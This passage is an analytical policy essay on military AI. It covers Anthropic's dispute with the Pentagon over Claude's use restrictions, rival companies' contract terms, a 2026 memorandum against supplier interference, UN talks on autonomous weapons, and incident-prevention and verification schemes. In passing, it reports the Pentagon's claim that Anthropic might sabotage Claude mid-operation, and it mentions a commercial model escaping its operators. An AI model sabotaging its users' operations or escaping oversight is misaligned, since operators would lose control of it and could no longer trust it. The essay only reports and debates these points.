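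Anthropic also argued from principle. It told the court that dropping the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and Amodei wrote that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values. The ban on mass surveillance depends mostly on arguments from principle. Amodei's main worry was that AI enables surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and a more capable Claude would make that worse. He also raised a concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

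Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a failure rate for Claude in choosing targets, so outsiders can't check the claim about weapons. Experiments in which language models changed their recommendations from one run to the next give it some support, although they tested advice about escalation rather than choosing targets. A contract could have tested the claim, for example by lifting the ban once independent testers had run 3,000 realistic trials without a wrong attack and a hostile team had failed to cause one. If Anthropic still refused, it would be objecting on principle. It would be hard to believe that the Pentagon's only concern was a supplier's veto if it rejected any such test.

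The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during an operation and that, as a matter of principle, no company should limit lawful military decisions. The government largely gave up the first claim in court, but the second doesn't depend on it.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accept

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions the agreements but doesn't give their terms. Public knowledge of the leading companies' terms comes from earlier statements and press reports.

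| Company | Wording on lawful use and human control | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", but the AI won't independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Whether any rule requires that control |
| Google | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose", but not autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | What is appropriate, and who decides |
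| xAI | Reportedly "all lawful use" | Everything the law doesn't settle |

OpenAI published its contract wording at the end of February, within a day or so of Anthropic's blacklisting. The clause restricts autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve or watch each attack, so a weapon could comply with both the directive and the clause while choosing its own targets. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would matter if the Pentagon's revised directive turned out to be looser.

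OpenAI also said it would keep its models on cloud servers, run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. Keeping a model on cloud servers makes it hard to build into a drone that must work under jamming, but a headquarters could still use the model to assign targets to that drone. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called the safety software "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but he was right that the software's value depends on what OpenAI is allowed to block, which is unclear from the published extracts.

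According to press reports in April, Google's terms say that its AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without suitable oversight, but give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If so, the restriction mostly states what both sides expect and gives Google little power to enforce it. Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted the Pentagon's standard in February, according to Axios, and appears not to have published any contract wording.

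A contract that allows every lawful use leaves open how much a person, rather than the weapon, must decide, because the law of war has no specific rule on this. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide the question, often in secret.

### What weapons makers say

Companies that build weapons have less reason to forbid military use, so their public positions mostly concern who makes the final decision.

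Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. He has also defended autonomous weapons, saying there is no "moral high ground" in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armour. That is a good argument against crude landmines, but it doesn't show that a particular smart weapon recognises buses well enough.

Congress hasn't banned weapons in which AI makes the final decision to kill, and the Pentagon's directive lets officials approve them. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, said in 2024 that the United States would never have such weapons. "Congress doesn't want that," he told TechCrunch. He was predicting what the government, his customer, would do, and his remark doesn't bind Shield AI.

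When Helsing announced its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024, it said that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. The words "on the loop" permit an autonomous weapon as long as somebody can stop it. Helsing's promise also does not specify which decisions are critical or what happens when jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone.

### The White House's answer

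Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, tries to take away suppliers' power to interfere with military AI. It tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, and that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

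The rule covers what a company could do, even if it never does it, so a supplier that can switch off a cloud service breaks the rule from the first day of the contract. Claude Gov, as Lin described it, seems to comply because Anthropic can't access a deployed copy. A model trained before delivery to refuse certain tasks is a harder case. If officials knew about the refusals and accepted them, the supplier hasn't secretly changed anything, but the refusals may still prevent use in battle. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether the officials' acceptance matters more than the effect in battle.

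The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, including subcontracted work, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. It names no company, but Breaking Defense read the clause as aimed at Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the clause as covering companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. That reading is plausible, but the memorandum's ban concerns the power to interfere, and a contract term that a company can't enforce gives it no such power.

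Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. They must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify whether they can renew an exception. Breaking Defense linked the exceptions to the National Security Agency's use of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The government may still want a company's best model after deciding it can't accept the company's terms.

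The memorandum's best idea is probably its instruction to buy from several suppliers. An army that can replace a model within weeks has less reason to fear any one company's refusal. But if every supplier has to accept the same "lawful use" terms, having more suppliers doesn't protect the people a weapon might wrongly attack.

### Who should set the limits

The argument for leaving the limits to governments starts with the fact that voters can remove a president who misuses force but not the head of an AI company. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology on which missions depend. Musk's refusal over Sevastopol shows why this worries governments. He may have been right that the attack would widen the war, but nobody had elected him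 to decide whether Ukraine should make it.

The argument is strongest against a company that can intervene after delivery, and much weaker against one that states its terms before anyone signs. A government that accepts a restriction in a contract uses its own authority to do so, and one that dislikes the restriction can buy elsewhere. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. It does not follow from the argument that the government must stop contractors from dealing with that company on unrelated work, as Hegseth tried to do.

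"The elected government" includes more than one decision-maker. The officials who demanded "any lawful use" also write the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, and could loosen them without a vote in Congress. Limits would have a better claim to democratic authority if Congress had debated and enacted them.

The opposing argument, that makers know how their products fail, is partly true. Anthropic has seen Claude make mistakes that a colonel hasn't seen, but it doesn't know the battlefield and can't see how the military uses Claude. The company that built and tested a drone is better placed than Anthropic to judge the drone's recognition software. A company that knows how its product fails has a duty to disclose those failures and a good reason to refuse to supply something it thinks will kill the wrong people, but it doesn't have the right to run a war. For example, an aircraft maker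 that knows a wing will crack above a certain speed should refuse to certify the aircraft beyond that speed, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the air force's targets.

A refusal may also achieve little. The Pentagon had eight other agreements within about two months of blacklisting Anthropic, and a less careful company may take over the work. Refusing can still be worthwhile if it makes a danger public or keeps the company's employees from doing something they think is wrong. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those urging the court to rehear the case in support of Anthropic.

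Both arguments allow a company to refuse before delivery, and neither gives it a good claim to hidden control afterwards. For the patrol aircraft that guards a port, a contract could put this into practice:

- The army keeps a working copy of the software on its own computers, so the supplier can't switch it off.
- The supplier discloses every failure it knows of, including those an enemy could cause, and reports new ones within days.
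- The supplier lists the tasks it has trained the software to refuse, and the army tests those refusals before fielding.
- The supplier may stop providing new versions, but only after giving the army enough notice to find a replacement.
- The army tells the supplier about wrong attacks, so that engineers can look for the cause.

The army would still set the aircraft's targets, area and hours. If the supplier thought those limits reckless, it could refuse to sign.

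### No published rules for enemy AI

None of these companies appears to have published rules for how its products should treat an enemy's AI. Their policies cover killing people, surveillance and human control, but not whether a model may design a pattern that makes an enemy drone misidentify a bus, or what it should do when an enemy system broadcasts a medical signal.

Anthropic's restriction on "lethal autonomous warfare" is unclear about weapons meant to destroy only machines. It plainly covers a system that chooses soldiers to kill, but it may not cover one that sends interceptors against uncrewed attack drones. Such an interceptor would still be lethal if it mistook a light aircraft for a drone. Under this wording, Anthropic could ban the system because of that risk or allow it where crewed aircraft are rare.

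Suppliers could fill part of this gap without limiting any lawful operation. They could train their models never to imitate the Red Cross or any other protected signal, and say so publicly. They could also tell buyers which decoys and altered markings fooled the software in tests. The details of those tests should stay confidential, because an enemy could use them too.

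## Agreeing limits with an adversary

A government can limit its own weapons and choose its terms with suppliers, but it can't limit an enemy's weapons without the enemy's consent. States have sought such consent mainly in Geneva, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, they have not agreed on any binding rules. Navies have had more success with modest agreements about how their ships behave when they meet, and some of those rules could extend to autonomous machines.

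### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals would ban autonomous weapons that no conditions could make acceptable and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets and the area and time in which they operate. Human Rights Watch (2026) called this two-tier structure "a valuable framework". Julien Thoeni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired November's conference, also described the coming talks in terms of these two tiers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

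Governments can accept the structure and still disagree about what to ban. The law already forbids any weapon that nobody could use lawfully, so banning only those weapons would add very little. A state that wants no new restrictions can therefore safely support such a ban.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed a much wider ban, covering autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and unpredictable ones. The remaining weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A civilian car full of soldiers is a lawful target only because the enemy is using it for military purposes, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it. This restriction would protect families in similar cars, but it would also give soldiers a reason to travel in civilian cars.

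The Red Cross's rule fits combat between machines less well. A shop-bought quadcopter that directs artillery is arguably a civilian object in military use, so the rule might bar an autonomous interceptor from attacking it. Yet shooting it down is one of the least objectionable uses of an autonomous weapon, because nobody is aboard. A treaty based on the rule would need an exception for small uncrewed aircraft near a front line.

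China's 2022 paper on "unacceptable" weapons would ban very little, because a weapon apparently needs all five of the paper's features to count as unacceptable. One of those features is killing regardless of circumstances or targets, which is already illegal. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China as favouring a ban "on use only", which would still let states develop and stockpile the weapons.

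Russia and the United States prefer to rely on existing law. An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States wanted experts to clarify how existing rules apply, and governments to voluntarily share how they follow them. In 2021 it had suggested a non-binding code of conduct, which got little support.

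The table applies these positions to four invented weapons.

| Weapon | Red Cross | China's 2022 paper | United States and Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An interceptor that attacks military drones over the sea | Allowed within limits | Not banned | Allowed if its use is lawful |
| A drone that hunts soldiers and has a working off switch | Banned | Not banned | Allowed if it can tell soldiers from civilians |
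| A drone that hunts any vehicle troops are using | May not attack civilian models | Not banned if people can stop it | Allowed if it can tell which vehicles troops are using |
| A drone that attacks whatever it finds and cannot be recalled | Banned | Banned if it also learns in unexpected ways | Already unlawful |

The positions differ most on the drone that hunts soldiers. The United States and Russia could accept it if its recognition software improved, but the Red Cross would oppose it however accurate it became.

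### The text the experts agreed

Between 2024 and 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings writing "elements" of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, stated that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen a paragraph on the last day.

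American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, with the United Nations' cameras off and civil society observers outside, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The group adopted the text by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

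The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for the parties a week later. The table shows his summary alongside the cuts IANS reported and the gaps the French delegation listed.

| Subject | What the text contains | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | A working description of lethal autonomous weapons | A final version, since governments may still revise it |
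| Existing law | The law of war applies, with related prohibitions and regulations | References to international law more widely |
| Human control | Control and human judgment, to ensure that weapons comply with the law | A person's review of targets that AI has identified, before the attack |
| Reducing risk | Measures at several stages of a weapon's life; people must be able to understand its use and expected effects | The words "predictable" and "reliable", and references to explaining and tracing its decisions |
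| Responsibility | Measures on responsibility and accountability | How to apply them in practice |

France also wanted rules on reviewing modified weapons and on how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. Both matter when an enemy adapts, because engineers will keep modifying the weapon and its designers may want it to adjust by itself.

The requirement that people understand a weapon's expected effects could restore part of what the diplomats cut, because understanding an attack's effects in advance requires being able to predict them at least roughly. A government that wanted strict rules could base a test on this requirement, but one that didn't could treat it as a call for better training manuals.

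The definition is wider than it may first appear. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes its core as the capacity to select a target without human intervention. On the last day of the talks, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected wording based on the system's purpose or primary function. An interceptor built to destroy drones would therefore probably count if it could also bring down a crewed aircraft. Including such interceptors is sensible, since the Patriot system, which was meant to stop missiles, killed three aircrew in 2003.

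According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also explained when a human has already chosen the target. The weapon isn't selecting if the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation, but if they have named only a class of target, such as a model of tank, it is selecting and the definition covers it. This comes close to the Pentagon's rule and has the same difficulty with a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Another United Nations transcript shows that Israel opposed tying the human's choice to the moment of engagement during the drafting, arguing that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the specific targets. That is reasonable for a missile that lands in two minutes, but if drones take twenty minutes to arrive, the tanks may be parked beside a school by then.

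The chair's summary doesn't cover combat between machines. The general rules would apply to it, but the chair didn't mention deceiving enemy software, sending false medical signals to a machine, or stopping two automated systems from escalating. Turkey came closest when it recorded its view that one paragraph on human control still lets a weapon perform functions that a person authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". That reading could cover a drone that shoots back at another drone, as well as one that shoots at a ship's crew.

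Turkey added that it understands "must" throughout the text to restate duties that each state already has. On that reading, even the strongest language in the document creates no new obligations for any government.

### The November conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the Guardian, reported that they wanted a treaty within a year.

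Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so one determined opponent could block them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The Americans had also suggested taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree a treaty in 15 months.

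Accounts of the other military powers' positions are harder to reconcile. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, also relaying the Guardian, lists European and NATO countries, Ukraine, China and Iran as supporting or being open to a new protocol. It then lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that opposed binding law. This may be partly because a government can support negotiations without wanting a binding result. In September, France had been willing to negotiate "a future instrument", which could mean a treaty or a political declaration.

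The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

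This is some progress on earlier mandates. In 2021 the parties agreed only to consider proposals and possible measures. In 2023 they told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations document (2025). They have now agreed to develop the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. But each of the 128 parties can still block the result, and the governments that cut the text in September will take part again in 2027.

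### The General Assembly and other routes

A month before the conference, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to the Red Cross, 163 states supported it. That is about 60 more than supported binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because the text the Red Cross quoted called for "an instrument" and didn't mention binding law. The Assembly also includes countries that aren't parties to the weapons convention.

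The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can stop it from opening treaty talks. Its resolutions aren't binding, and any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined. Governments have gone outside the consensus system before, for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The convention's last outright ban, on blinding lasers, dates from 1995, and a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions followed in 2003. According to the Guardian, which omits the 2003 protocol, the consensus rule has kept the convention from producing any new weapons law in 30 years.

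India, South Korea and Russia all warned in September against moving the subject to another forum. Their argument has some merit when the aim is to restrain a particular enemy. If Ukraine joined a treaty that Russia rejected, the treaty would limit only Ukraine's drones. It might still put pressure on suppliers in countries that had joined and make some weapons harder to justify publicly, but neither effect would immediately protect Ukrainian soldiers from Russian drones.

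Austria had warned that another round of discussion wouldn't settle the remaining disputes. Two more years of drafting won't remove the choice between strong rules that the main military powers ignore and weak rules that they accept. Meanwhile, a state with a hostile neighbour can seek a much narrower agreement with it.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes maneuvered dangerously. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated only what crews did when they met and let both navies keep all their ships and weapons.

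The agreement has a few main parts:

- Ships follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and a ship that is watching another stays far enough away not to endanger it.
- Crews use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do.
- Ships don't simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and aircraft don't simulate attacks on ships.
- Each side warns mariners and pilots, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger them.
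- The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

The annual meetings matter because they let naval officers discuss a near miss without turning it into a dispute between governments. The agreement also bans actions that a captain can see, such as pointing a gun at a ship, so nobody has to prove hostile intent before complaining.

Dangerous encounters became less common, but they didn't stop. Rules of behaviour work poorly when one side wants a confrontation. In 1988, for example, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

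The agreement also leaves out uncrewed ships and aircraft, a gap its drafters had no reason to notice. It defines a ship as having a crew under naval discipline and covers only "manned" aircraft, so it didn't apply to the American MQ-9 drone involved in an incident over the Black Sea in March 2023. According to the United States, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on the drone and then hit its propeller. Russia denied the contact.

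### An incidents agreement for machines

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the think tank CNAS, proposes an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous systems behave when those systems encounter each other. The likely tools are signals, safe distances, marked zones and hotlines, and the use of autonomous systems affects how well each one works.

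**Signals.** An uncrewed boat could broadcast that nobody is aboard, and warn others when it is about to turn or has lost its link. The claim that nobody is aboard is easy to believe, because a navy gains little by falsely telling an enemy that a crewed boat is empty. A claim that people are aboard is much less credible, since a navy could make it to protect an empty boat. Broadcasting that a boat is empty may also attract fire, because people are more willing to shoot down a drone when they expect little retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg found in his wargames. Navies could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to treat an attack on a boat that sends this signal as a serious incident.

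**Safe distances.** In 1972 the Soviet Union wanted fixed distances, and the United States preferred to leave them to the captain's judgment. Software needs a number. The distance has to cover the time that someone needs to react:

distance = closing speed × reaction time.

Two uncrewed boats heading towards each other at 30 knots each close at 60 knots, so a separation of one nautical mile gives them a minute. That is enough time for software to turn the boats away and perhaps for an operator to notice. If a duty officer needs ten minutes to reach a counterpart by phone, the boats would have to start ten nautical miles apart. Two drones flying at 185 kilometres an hour each would have to start about 62 kilometres apart. A distance rule can therefore prevent collisions, but it gives governments time to talk only if the two sides stay very far apart.

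**Marked zones.** Two states could agree to keep autonomous weapons away from a border, a strait or each other's coastal bases. A separate monitor on board each weapon can enforce this limit. But radar can detect a drone in the zone without showing whether a person is flying it. Banning all armed uncrewed systems from the zone, including remotely piloted ones, would be simpler. Both armies would give up some harmless patrols, but neither would have to guess what software the other was running.

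**Hotlines.** A phone line is too slow to stop an exchange that repeats every two seconds. It becomes useful once each side's weapons have paused automatic retaliation, because the pause gives people something to discuss. It could also carry warnings. For example, a state that had lost control of an armed drone could give its position and heading and invite the other side to shoot it down. The officer who answers needs the authority to stop weapons, or at least a direct line to someone who has it. The other side also has to take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

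Even a good agreement of this kind would apply mainly in peacetime or a crisis. Once two states are at war, their weapons may lawfully attack each other's equipment without warning, and neither side will give way to an enemy boat. The agreement is meant to keep a malfunction or near miss from starting the war, so it would have done almost nothing to protect the villages under Ukraine's air defences.

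### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China have taken a first step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump and Xi met again at an Asia-Pacific summit in the week of the Geneva conference. The United States said the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The Guardian's account, as Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine relay it, gives only the American version and mentions no commitment. By comparison, both governments endorsed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

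The channel would be useful for weapons only if both armed forces connected it to the people who operate those weapons. "AI incident" could mean a commercial model that escapes its operators or a drone that fires on a frigate, and different officials would handle each. The two sides could start by listing the events that require a call, such as losing contact with an armed machine near the other's forces. They could then practise a call about a simulated malfunction to learn how long it takes to reach the right officer at night.

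### What each side can check

Limits on drone software are harder to verify than limits on missile silos. Inspectors can count silos, and a state needs months to dig another, but an army can change the software on a thousand drones overnight after inspectors leave. It also has good reason not to show an enemy its code, because the enemy could search it for weaknesses. Turkey said in Geneva that the experts' text cannot be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, and other governments probably take the same position.

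Cryptography can help a little. Before a deployment, a state could compute a digital fingerprint of the file that sets its weapons' limits and deposit the fingerprint with a neutral country. After an incident, it could reveal the file, and anyone could check that the fingerprint matched. This would prove that the limits existed beforehand, but investigators would need to recover the weapon's memory intact to prove that it was running them.

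Outside observers must therefore rely mostly on behaviour, which sometimes proves a breach but almost never proves compliance. If a battery fires a tenth of a second after a target appears, no person approved the shot, because nobody can react that fast. If it fires after ten seconds, a person may have approved the shot, or the software may have waited. The wreck in Zaporizhzhia similarly left it unclear who had chosen the target.

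Whether a state will cheat depends on more than detection. Let *G* be what it gains by breaking the limit, *p* the chance that the other side finds out, and *L* what it loses if that happens. A state that cares only about these costs has reason to comply when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, in invented units, that a state gains 10 by cheating and loses *L* = 50 if it is caught, which happens with probability *p*. If the limit is a line on the sea that radar monitors, *p* might be 0.9, and the expected loss of 45 far exceeds the gain. If the limit is human approval of each attack, *p* might be 0.05, so the expected loss is 2.5 and the state can expect to gain by cheating. War also reduces *L*, because a state that is already under attack has less goodwill to lose. If *L* falls to 5, the state gains by cheating even when detection is certain.

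Peacetime compliance is therefore weak evidence that an army will comply in wartime. An army could keep a human in the loop through ten years of exercises and install different software on the first day of fighting. This is less of a problem for an agreement on safe distances, because most of its benefit comes before fighting starts.

The table compares some possible limits on the same basis. The last column matters most to a state that distrusts its enemy.

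| Limit | What the other side can see | What cheating gains | Worth keeping if the enemy ignores it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a set distance from the other side's ships in peacetime | Nearly everything, by radar | Closer surveillance | Usually, because it prevents collisions |
| Keep armed uncrewed systems out of a border zone | Most entries | A head start in an attack | Only if other forces can guard the zone |
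| Have a person approve each attack on people | Very little | Speed, and attacks that continue under jamming | Yes, where approval protects civilians |
| Have a person approve each shot at an incoming drone | Very little | Survival against a large salvo | No |
| Never let software attack a nuclear warning radar | The attack, but not who decided on it | Little, unless the state wants a nuclear crisis | Yes |
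| Cap automatic retaliation | The number of weapons fired | More damage in the first minutes | Yes, if its forces can survive those minutes |

Several of these limits don't need a treaty. A state that refuses to let software attack nuclear warning radars avoids a catastrophe that would also destroy its own cities, whatever the enemy has promised. A cap on its own retaliation slows an exchange even if the enemy has no cap. But if only one state requires human approval of every interception, it may lose a city it is defending. That requirement would also be a poor subject for a treaty, since neither side could check the other's compliance and both would have strong reasons to cheat.

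A state can also announce limits that it means to keep anyway. If it publicly rules out automatic strikes across a border, the enemy has less reason to see a stray drone as the start of an invasion. Announcing a limit carries little risk when the enemy can't exploit it, but other limits are safer kept secret. If a state reveals how long its patrol aircraft stays armed after losing contact, the enemy knows how long to jam it.
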